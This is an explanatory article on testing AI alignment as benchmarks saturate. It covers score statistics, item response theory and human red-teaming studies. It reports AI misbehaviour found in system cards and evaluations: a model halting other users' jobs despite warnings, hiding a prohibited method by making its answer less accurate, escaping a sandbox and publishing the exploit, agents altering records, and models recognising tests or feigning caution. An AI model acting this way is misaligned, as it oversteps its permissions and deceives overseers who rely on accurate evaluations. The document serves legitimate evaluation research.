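# Testing AI alignment through open-ended adversarial conversation when benchmarks near their ceiling

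## Alignment tests and the benchmark ceiling

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI model pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set for it. Misalignment is a tendency to act against those intentions, whether or not a user asks for it. The behaviour of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants) comes from training rather than line-by-line programming. Nobody can reliably determine that behaviour by inspecting the finished model, so developers test it. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts or scenarios with a fixed scoring rule, so that developers can give many models the same test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that evaluations help to identify systems that may need stronger safeguards, and that they inform governance decisions in areas such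 as cybersecurity.

The best models now score close to the maximum on many alignment benchmarks, so these benchmarks cannot rank them. One response is to have human testers talk with a model without a fixed script, adapt to its replies and try to elicit misaligned behaviour. Whether these adversarial conversations add anything depends on what the benchmarks measured and why they stop being informative near the top of the scale.

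### What an alignment test is a test of

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is how likely the model is to do it. A model may be able to write ransomware and still decline whenever a user asks. Alignment tests are about propensity, and a model can become more dangerous even as its bad propensities shrink. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, describes such a case. The new model looked safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on every assessment that isolated propensity. Early versions still caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, and Anthropic attributes the risk mainly to the model's greater ability and the new uses that came with it. In one incident, a researcher wanted to end a single evaluation job, and the model ended all similar jobs, including other people's, despite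 specific warnings to be careful.

It also matters whether a model misbehaves at a user's request, such as by helping with fraud or explosives, or on its own initiative, such as by deceiving its user or working around a rule. In one case of the second kind, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally found the exact answer to an estimation question through a prohibited method. Instead of reporting this, it worked the question out again and reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate. A single episode can contain both kinds of behaviour. When a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test computer), the model did so, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

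A test of compliance suggests bad behavior in the prompt and checks whether the model goes along with it. Good results on refusals are therefore weak evidence about what a model does unprompted. Testing initiative requires giving the model an opportunity to behave badly, and perhaps a temptation, without suggesting that it do so.

### Items and scores

The Anthropic Red Team set is a typical compliance benchmark. It consists of dialogues that people wrote to draw harmful answers out of a model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 of them. Each reply counts as safe (1) or unsafe (0), and the model's score is the average, so a score of 0.98 means 20 unsafe replies out of 1,000.

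Honesty items need a slightly more complex setup. One of Anthropic's tests asks the model about a made-up concept twice, first directly (does X exist?) and then in a question that assumes X exists (how do people typically apply X?). The model counts as dishonest if it denies that X exists when asked directly but answers the second question as if X were real. Another test consists of 500 prompts that require running code or reading a file when no such tool is connected. The model fails if it invents a result instead of saying that the tool is missing.

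*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tests initiative by giving the model a professional role in a field such as healthcare or financial fraud, with a system ready to deploy. The model can INSPECT the available safety evidence, or SKIP it and deploy at once. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a cancellation scores zero. Deploying without inspecting therefore has a higher expected score than cancelling whenever the chance *p* of failure is under 40%, because 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* is then positive. A model that inspects sees a finding and must then halt, proceed or choose a partial fix. The benchmark has 900 environments, which vary the field and four other factors. A model can make the error being tested without receiving a harmful request from a user.

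Most safety benchmarks have a similar structure, even though their items differ. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only known risks that the designers specified beforehand. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, so in the rest a mildly unpleasant joke and a working weapon recipe can lower a model's score by the same amount.

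A model that refused every request would score 1.0 on the Red Team set, which measures the proportion of safe answers, but it would be useless. Anthropic therefore also tests models on harmless requests, of which Mythos Preview refused 0.06%. The scoring rule in R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of AI agents at work, also rewards a constant answer. The model has to label each record safe or unsafe, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) calculates the score for labelling every record unsafe. R-Judge uses the F1 score, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that are labelled unsafe. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, the constant answer scores 2π/(1 + π). On R-Judge π is 0.527, so the constant answer scores 0.69. Five real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all of them did discriminate between safe and unsafe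 records.

### When a benchmark is saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed on that benchmark. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the paper calls this stagnation. A stagnated benchmark may separate models again once a better kind of model arrives.

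The study measures saturation using the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark. A score *s* over *n* independent items has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is the typical size of the random error from using only *n* items. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. A gap smaller than 1.96 times its standard error is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap divided by its standard error. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

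Crowding at the top seems to be common, but the exact figure of "nearly half" depends on how the index is defined. To keep enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* in the formula with its square root, so a test of 500 items counts as if it had about 22. With plain *n*, the benchmarks keep roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same one of the study's five bands, from very low to very high. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, wherever that score lies, so some of the 29 may be stagnated in the strict sense.

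### Safety tests near the top of the scale

Those 60 benchmarks mostly test capabilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. The clearest figure for safety comes from Spagliardi and colleagues, who found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team set. On HarmBench, a set of 400 direct harmful requests, 19 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00. But on three of the study's six benchmarks, no model scored above 0.95, though one of the three, WMDP-Bio, is a quiz on hazardous biology that counts wrong answers as safe, so it measures knowledge more than conduct.

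A benchmark can still distinguish between models when many score above 0.95. Two of the Red Team scores in the study are 0.957 and 0.999, which on 1,000 items means 43 unsafe replies against one. That gap is more than six standard errors wide, so the test can tell the two models apart. Item response theory, a method from educational testing that weighs items by how well they separate candidates, can recover more of the order among high-scoring models. Ranking becomes difficult among models with only a handful of failures each.

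Some of Anthropic's own tests have reached this ceiling. The Mythos Preview card includes a suite of over 100 coding tasks on which the company rates six aspects of behaviour from 0 to 10. One aspect is honesty, which means that the model grounds its claims in what its tools actually returned. Anthropic compared three Claude models and writes that "All three models essentially saturate this measure." The made-up-concept test had already saturated by the time of the previous model, and the company rebuilt it to be harder.

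Harder test items do not always bring scores below the ceiling or separate models. Anthropic has a difficult set of harmful requests as well as a standard one. On the difficult set, the rates of harmless replies were 99.14% for Mythos Preview, 99.19% for Opus 4.6 and 99.27% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with overlapping margins of error of about 0.1 points each. Mythos Preview did better on the difficult set than on the standard one (97.84%).

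### What 499 out of 500 can and cannot show

Suppose two models take the same 500-item safety test, and one gives 497 safe answers and the other 499. Their scores are 0.994 and 0.998, a gap of 0.004. The standard error of the gap is √((0.994 × 0.006 + 0.998 × 0.002)/500), which is also about 0.004. The gap would have to be nearly twice as large to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

That formula is rough when failures are so few, but a direct count doesn't support the ranking either. The two models had four failures in all. If they were equally safe, each failure would be a coin toss between them, and four tosses split 3–1 or more unevenly in 10 of 16 possible outcomes. For that probability to fall below the customary 5%, with one failure for the better model, the other would need eight, a score of 492.

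A longer test would help, but if the two failure rates stayed at 0.6% and 0.2%, the gap would reach the 95% threshold only at about 1,900 items per model, and a tester would need roughly 3,900 for an 80% chance of detecting it. The same pair of scores shows how much the saturation index depends on its square root. If 499 and 497 were the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard, the index would be 0.96 under the study's convention and 0.37 with plain *n*. Published comparisons often omit this kind of analysis. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

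A model can get a perfect score on a test and still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that fails 1% of the time therefore has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300 trials of a test. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can rule out, at the usual 95% level, only failure rates above roughly 1%. In general, the upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million.

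In Anthropic's monitoring of its coding tool, clear cases of a model covering up wrongdoing appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts, all from earlier versions of Mythos Preview. A benchmark of a few hundred items would almost certainly miss such a case unless its scenarios made a cover-up far more likely than ordinary work does. Good alignment items are designed to do this, so the failure rate on the test doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

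The bound also assumes independent trials. Anthropic had a suite of scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. Three hundred clean runs on such a suite are strong evidence about those three situations, but as evidence about situations in general they are closer to three trials than to 300.

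### Four ways to get a near-perfect score

The blogger Zvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model aces every quantitative test for some property, either we should presume it has the property or we needed better tests. But tests can be deficient in more than one way, and a near-perfect alignment score has at least four possible explanations, including that the model behaves well.

High scores may mean that the model is well behaved. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark is not a defect, because it means the task is solved. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date by essentially all available measures, and in July it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model on its automated audit. Both statements may be true, and the scores may be high because the models are good. But a high score is weaker evidence of alignment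 than of ability, because a model that would misbehave in use can pass a conduct test by behaving well during the test, while a model that cannot do long division has no similar way to pass a new long-division test.

Or the items may be too easy, either overall or in the areas the designers happened to test. A test that 87% of models pass, as on the Red Team set, is not hard. The Mythos Preview card illustrates the second possibility. Anthropic had just added a category of requests about illegal and controlled substances to its standard set. Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of these, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6, but its score across all categories stayed near 98%. Without the new category, that test would not have revealed the weakness.

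The model may have been trained on the test items, either because the questions leaked into the training text or because the developer trained on something very similar. The blackmail scenarios are the best-known case. According to Blockport's *Anthropic* account, the company trained small Claude models on artificial scenarios that mirrored the test, and the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained why the behaviour was wrong, it fell to about 3%. The larger drop may reflect a lesson that carries beyond the test, but a test that resembles the training material is a poor way to check. In a follow-up in the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, then ran new workplace simulations and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Keeping test questions secret is the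 obvious precaution. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, but they had only four private ones, so this is weak evidence either way.

Finally, the model may have recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Anthropic withheld the full blackmail-suite results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the test in all three scenarios, and the company did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview chances to sabotage AI safety research and found no sabotage in the runs where nothing had nudged it in that direction. They also found that the model could often tell their tests from real use when asked. They advised interpreting the lack of sabotage cautiously, since a model might sabotage very rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would notice. How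 often models recognise tests varies widely with the model and the scenario.

The score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because it is likely under all of them. The odds between two explanations after a result are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each explanation. Suppose a well-behaved model and a badly behaved model that recognises the test each have a 95% chance of scoring above 0.99. The ratio is 1, so a score of 0.998 leaves the odds between the two unchanged. A score of 0.70 would have been far more informative, because a well-behaved model would hardly ever produce it. In this sense, Ulurmak and Kurban hold that saturation weakens what one can infer from small differences in scores without proving a benchmark invalid.

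These explanations can all be true of the same model. The Red Team dialogues date from 2022. They may be easy for any 2026 model, they may have entered training data in the years since, and developers have spent those years training models to refuse the kind of requests they contain.

To judge which explanation for a near-ceiling score is more likely, a tester needs a result that is more probable under one explanation than another. A model whose training covered the old items should do worse on new items of the same difficulty, while a well-behaved model should do about as well as before. If a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a flaw still passed, that would be evidence that the items don't detect the flaw. Both methods are less likely to expose a model that behaves well because it recognises the test, since it may well recognise the next one too.

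## What fixed tests can still show near the ceiling

A raw score counts every item equally, although some items separate models much better than others. Item response theory weights the items to account for this. A raw score also records only whether an answer passed, not the rest of the transcript. A method from October 2026 uses the transcripts to compare how different models reached correct answers.

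### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the probability P that a particular model passes a particular item. The usual two-parameter version is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) describes the model, while *a* and *b* describe the item. On a safety test a pass is a safe answer, so a higher θ means the model is more likely to answer safely. The difficulty *b* is the value of θ at which the chance of a pass is 50%. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. For example, if an item has *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, two models with θ of 0 and 2 pass with probabilities 0.38 and 0.62, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model is safer. If *a* is 3 instead, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95.

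A program estimates all these numbers together from a table of which models passed which items. The scale of θ is arbitrary, so researchers usually fix it by assuming a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. The method also assumes that, for a model with a given θ, the answers to different items are independent, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains. Near-copies of one item, like the variants in Anthropic's blackmail suite, violate this assumption and make the estimate of θ look more precise than it is.

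### An example with three items

Suppose that earlier models' answers have given three items these parameters:

| Item | Discrimination *a* | Difficulty *b* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

The best estimate of θ for a new model is the value that makes its answers most probable, after allowing for the assumed normal distribution. Setting the derivative of the log-probability to zero gives the condition

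θ + Σ*a*P = the sum of *a* over the items the model passed

where Σ runs over all three items and each P depends on θ. For a model that fails only item A, the right-hand side is 1 + 2 = 3, and the solution is θ = 0.96. The other cases work the same way:

| Failed item | Raw score | Sum of *a* over passed items | θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2/3 | 3 | 0.96 |
| B | 2/3 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
| C | 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
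| None | 3/3 | 3.5 | 1.18 |

Three models with the same raw score get three different values of θ, and failing item C lowers θ the most because C has the highest discrimination, *a*. If all three items had the same *a*, the three models would tie, even if the items differed in difficulty. Difficulty matters when comparing models that answered different items. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "capability" means in AI testing, warns that readers can easily misinterpret differences in θ, because θ is a quantity in a statistical model, not accuracy itself.

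The standard error of θ is 1/√(1 + Σ*a*²P(1 − P)). It is 0.67 for the model that failed item A and 0.73 for the one that failed item C. Their θ estimates differ by 0.71, and that difference has a standard error of about 1, so three items are far too few to rank these models.

The term *a*²P(1 − P) is the item's information, or how much the item adds to the precision of θ. It is largest when the model has an even chance of passing. With *a* = 1, an item that a model passes 99.9% of the time carries only 1/250 as much information as one it passes half the time. This is a problem for a test on which the best models pass nearly every item.

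### θ near the ceiling

In June 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues fitted this model to six safety benchmarks. Among the 67 models with raw scores above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team set, θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were nearly five units apart in θ. The researchers conclude that θ ranks the safest models more finely than raw scores do.

But θ ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Most of what it did was stretch the scale, which the formula would do even if every item were the same. Imagine 1,000 identical items with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and leave out the assumed distribution of θ. A raw score *s* then corresponds to θ = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), so 0.957 becomes 3.1 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The models are now 3.8 units apart, although θ contains nothing that the raw score did not.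 (The study's own estimates include the assumed distribution, which pulls extreme values towards zero, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.)

The uncertainty in θ grows along with the gaps. In the same imaginary test, a model with one failure has a θ of 6.9 with a standard error of 1.0, and a model with three failures has a θ of 5.8 with a standard error of 0.6. The gap of 1.1 is about as large as its own standard error, so θ can't separate these two models any better than the raw scores can. Spagliardi and colleagues give the formula for the standard error of θ but don't report a standard error or interval for any individual model.

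Item response theory could still add information by taking into account which items a model failed. That requires good estimates of *a*, and for an item that nearly every model passes, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the public leaderboard that supplied the June study's Red Team and HarmBench results. They found too little variation in the Red Team answers to model them item by item. The June study checked its model's fit, but against the same answers it had used for fitting.

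The small number of models is a wider problem. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for. A school test may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, whereas a benchmark may have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that 30 test-takers are too few to recover the item parameters well and recommend checking a fit on simulated data. The Red Team fit estimated 2,000 item parameters from 77 models.

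θ separates a score of 0.957 from one of 0.999, as the raw score already does, but the study doesn't show that θ reliably ranks models with only a few failures each.

### Whether "safety" is one trait

A single θ also assumes that one trait underlies the answers. The largest check so far is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published in August. The study collected 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in all, estimated a separate θ for each benchmark, and examined which of these rose and fell together.

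Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models. Models high on one factor, refusal strictness, refuse harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but they also tend to refuse the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which look harmful but aren't. Another factor, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01). The third, contextual harm, covers AdvBench and a set of health questions, and has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. Some statistical criteria support two factors and others support three, so the researchers' firm result is that there are at least two.

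An average over such benchmarks can therefore be misleading, because a model that does well on one may tend to do badly on another. For example, the correlation between TruthfulQA and a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual literary styles was −0.56.

A single benchmark can measure more than one trait. Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench items and predicted held-out answers better with three traits than with one. The traits corresponded to direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorised them in training, which has little to do with its willingness to help build a weapon. When they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single overall θ, the two companies' models still performed differently on 13 items. When they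 scored the three groups of items separately, only one item still showed a difference.

### Short adaptive tests

Once researchers have estimated the item parameters, they don't need to give every item to every new model. In an adaptive test, a program picks the item that is most informative at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the answer, and picks again. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten such items were enough to approximate the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, at 1–3% of the usual cost. The estimates had 18–34% less error than those from ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated with the full ones at 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage faded in longer tests. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

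These tests save money, but they don't raise the ceiling, because they are designed to reproduce the score on the full benchmark. They also save less when many models score near the top. In the June study, no model scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024, and an adaptive test needed only 6 of its 5,694 items to reach a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full benchmark. On the Red Team set, it needed 51 of 1,000 items to reach the same correlation.

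### Detecting a model on its best behaviour

Item response theory can also flag suspicious patterns of answers. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones has an improbable pattern for its θ, even if its total score looks normal. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern is, and examiners use them to look for cheating in human tests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a fixed test to look for sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance, as when a model hides a dangerous skill. Here the models instead looked safer than they were, because a system prompt told them that they were being evaluated and should act with maximum caution. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the detection threshold so that 10% of normal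 models would also be flagged.

The statistic caught 90% of the runs in which a model was cautious only in its weakest category, and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like a genuinely safer one. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of runs in every condition.

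The comparison with an earlier θ works only if the model was behaving normally when researchers made the earlier estimate. A model that recognises every test would have been just as cautious then. The person-fit check can detect little at the ceiling, because a perfect score is not an improbable pattern for a model with a high θ. The researchers caution that their models were following a prompt, and that a scheming model could vary its answers in ways that are harder to catch. Their sample also did not include the 2026 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

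### Comparing transcripts of correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* examines whether correct answers still contain information about a model's ability. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and treated an item as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved it. For each new model, they kept only correct solutions to saturated items, so that scores could not distinguish one model from another, and used those solutions to try to predict the model's ability (θ) on the harder items.

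The best method used another language model as a judge. The researchers gave it a task and two correct transcripts, one from the new model and one from an older reference model whose θ they knew, and it judged which came from the more capable model. They presented each pair in both orders, in case position affected the result. If the judge picked the new model *w* times out of *n*, they calculated ln((*w* + 1)/(*n* − *w* + 1)), a smoothed version of the log odds. They used comparisons between pairs of reference models to estimate *k*, the change in this number per unit of θ. Dividing the log odds by *k* gives the new model's distance from the reference model. For example, if the judge picks the new model in 14 of 20 comparisons and *k* is 0.5, the log odds are ln(15/7) = 0.76, which puts the new model about 1.5 units above the reference. The final estimate is a weighted average over all reference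 models and benchmarks.

Across 16 new models, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26. Predicting the reference models' average θ for every new model gave an error of 1.37, and asking the judge to rate one transcript at a time on a scale from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01.

The method worked best in coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple average in four of the ten half-year periods tested. The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges calibrated on older models placed these reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low in mathematics. One example in the paper suggests that judges may reward the look of a good solution. On a physics question, the judge preferred the transcript with the fuller derivation, whichever transcript came first, and missed a false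 statement in it.

### What the comparison would need for alignment

The researchers showed all this for capability. The method would work for alignment only if safe answers differed in ways that predict unsafe behaviour elsewhere, which they probably sometimes do. When Mythos Preview failed to report that it had found an answer by a prohibited method, the evidence was in its reasoning. But two one-sentence refusals of the same request give a judge almost nothing to compare. Comparison would be even harder without the reasoning, which developers of closed models often don't show. In the capability study, removing the reasoning from coding transcripts raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62.

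Calibration would be harder too. In the capability study, the reference models' θ came from harder items. An alignment study would need reference models whose degree of alignment is already known, and another near-perfect score can't establish that. Researchers could train flaws into some models and test whether the judge detects them, though a judge that detects planted flaws may miss flaws that arise in ordinary training. They would also need to calibrate separately for each trait, because truthfulness and refusal are only weakly correlated.

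The judge would also have to resist deception. A misaligned model that recognises a test has a reason to sound conscientious, and a judge that rewards derivations that look thorough might reward that pretence too.

### Items that nobody wrote

Even if all these methods worked, the evidence would still come from answers to questions that someone thought to ask. Item response theory reweights those answers, adaptive testing uses fewer of the questions, and the judge reads the answers more closely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that recovering a benchmark's score from fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Reanalysing Mythos Preview's answers to Anthropic's older requests would probably not have revealed its weakness on illegal and controlled substances.

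## How free-form adversarial conversations are run

In a free-form conversation, the tester decides what to ask next after reading each reply, instead of using questions written in advance. The result therefore depends on who the tester is, what they are looking for, what access they have and how long they keep going.

The best-documented early example comes from Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that 324 people made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from the company's chatbots. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail so that researchers can study the failures. The dialogues in the Red Team benchmark come from this study.

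### Who the testers are

Ganguli and colleagues hired 307 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through the freelance platform Upwork. The Upwork testers earned $20 an hour. The Mechanical Turk testers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Some reused one sentence and changed only a word or two each time, which produced many attacks but little information. About 50 people of varying skill made some 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, so the collection mostly reflects what they thought of trying.

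The researchers didn't know what expertise their testers had. Some testers asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine and then had to rate their own success, possibly without knowing enough chemistry to tell whether the instructions would work. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally found successful types of attack that aren't in the collection. A low success rate can mean that a model is robust, or that the testers didn't know which attacks to try. The researchers suggest bringing in outside organisations that specialise in particular fields.

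### What the testers look for

The researchers told testers to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive or harmful things, and let them decide what counted as harmful. Testers saw a short list of example topics and had to stick to one topic per conversation.

Reviewers later labelled the topics of 1,000 conversations. The five most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying, roughly as expected from these instructions. The label "other" was also common, even though reviewers had 20 labels to choose from. Limiting testers to a fixed list of harms would probably have excluded some of those conversations.

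These instructions mainly test compliance. A tester who is interested in the model's own initiative has to avoid hinting at the bad behaviour.

Avoiding hints is hard, because even the tone of a question can change the answer. Anthropic has one model interview another about its circumstances, and prompts some interviewers to lead towards positive answers and others towards negative ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that this changed Claude Mythos 5's average rating of its own situation by 0.85 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The model's average in ordinary interviews was 4.51, where 4 is neutral, so leading questions changed the rating by more than its distance from neutral. By September, Anthropic had reported somewhat smaller effects of 0.69 points for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 0.58 for Claude Opus 5.

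### What access they get

The 2022 testers had only a chat window. At each turn it showed them two replies from the model, and they picked the more harmful one. This gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply and gave the researchers pairs of replies for training.

Generating two replies per turn instead of one also raises the success rate. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A four-turn conversation with one reply per turn then has a 19% chance of containing at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.95^4). With two replies per turn, the chance is 34% (1 − 0.95^8). Letting testers start again after a failure has a similar effect. A tester who has ten four-turn conversations with one reply per turn has an 87% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tries each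 tester had.

The researchers assigned models to testers at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. This makes comparisons between models fairer, since a tester who knows a model has a reputation for safety might try harder or rate the result differently.

Testers of current models also need to know which system they are talking to. Developers usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than it did without those instructions, both in single messages and in longer conversations. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has filters for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead and the app notifies the user, so a tester who missed the notice would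 be rating the wrong model.

Outside organisations can get more access than a chat window provides. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, the evaluation group METR (2026) had direct access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR was assessing the model's ability to do AI research, but similar access would help testers who hold adversarial conversations. A tester with only a chat window might have missed Mythos Preview's use of a prohibited method, which showed up in its reasoning.

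### How long they talk and what the researchers record

Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns per conversation but set no strict limit, and most conversations lasted between one and four turns. Short conversations take little effort and allow many separate attempts, but they can't reveal behaviour that takes dozens of messages to develop.

Single-message tests and longer conversations can also reveal different weaknesses. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

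If testers can stop whenever they like, a conversation without a harmful reply may mean that the model resisted the attack or that the tester gave up early. A fixed length avoids this ambiguity but may cut off a conversation just as it becomes interesting.

Before each conversation, the 2022 testers wrote a short description of their plan, which lets a later reader check whether they got what they were after. Afterwards they rated their success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale. Testers judged that they had succeeded about 35% of the time, though other readers often disagreed with them.

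The researchers also recorded which reply the tester chose from each pair. They used choices from attacks on one of the models to train a preference model, which gives any reply a harmlessness score. They scored each conversation by its lowest-scoring reply. Using the average instead made little difference to the results.

### Results of the 2022 study

The study compared four types of chatbot, each in three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) were on the largest prompted model because the researchers needed those conversations to train the preference model.

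| Type | How it works | Testers' ratings | Score of the worst reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | A language model with one example dialogue | No clear trend with size | No clear trend with size |
| Prompted | The same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue | About the same as plain | About the same as plain |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies and the preference model selects the two least harmful | Hardest to attack | Hard to attack at every size |
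| Reinforcement learning | The prompted model, trained further to earn high scores from the preference model | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as size grows; level with rejection sampling at the largest size |

The paper's main finding is that, among models trained with reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to attack. The evidence is weaker than it first appears because the trend shows up in the harmlessness score, which these models were trained to maximise, but not in the testers' own ratings. The larger models may have been safer, or they may only have been better at earning high scores. Differences between testers don't seem to explain the trend, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for each tester's skill, the harmfulness of their plans and the platform that recruited them.

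Models that used rejection sampling did well on both measures, but the researchers thought these models were often harmless because they were evasive. As with the Red Team benchmark, testers would also have to ask for ordinary help to notice that a model has become useless.

In earlier work with fixed prompts, Anthropic had found that prompting models with the 14 example dialogues made them less toxic, especially the largest ones. When people conversed with the models, the dialogues made no discernible difference. The researchers suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people who could respond to the model. The two studies used different measures, so this is only a possible explanation, but it's an early case in which a safety measure looked effective on a fixed test and ineffective against human testers.

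### Red teaming in 2026

Much of the red teaming now published uses single messages rather than conversations. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Nineteen worked with single messages and three with longer exchanges. Twenty described red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible prompts, with the aim of covering as much of it as possible and finding attacks that work. The other two treated it as a classification problem, with labels for what counts as harmful.

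Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, which usually meant accepting the datasets' definitions of harm. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Four collected data from people interacting with models. One of these teams fixed 22 categories of risk before its sessions began, while another read users' conversations and then sorted them into six groups. Fixed categories make it easier to check planned topics, but testers may overlook harms that nobody listed. Drawing categories from the transcripts can capture unexpected harms, though the results depend more on the judgement of whoever sorts the conversations.

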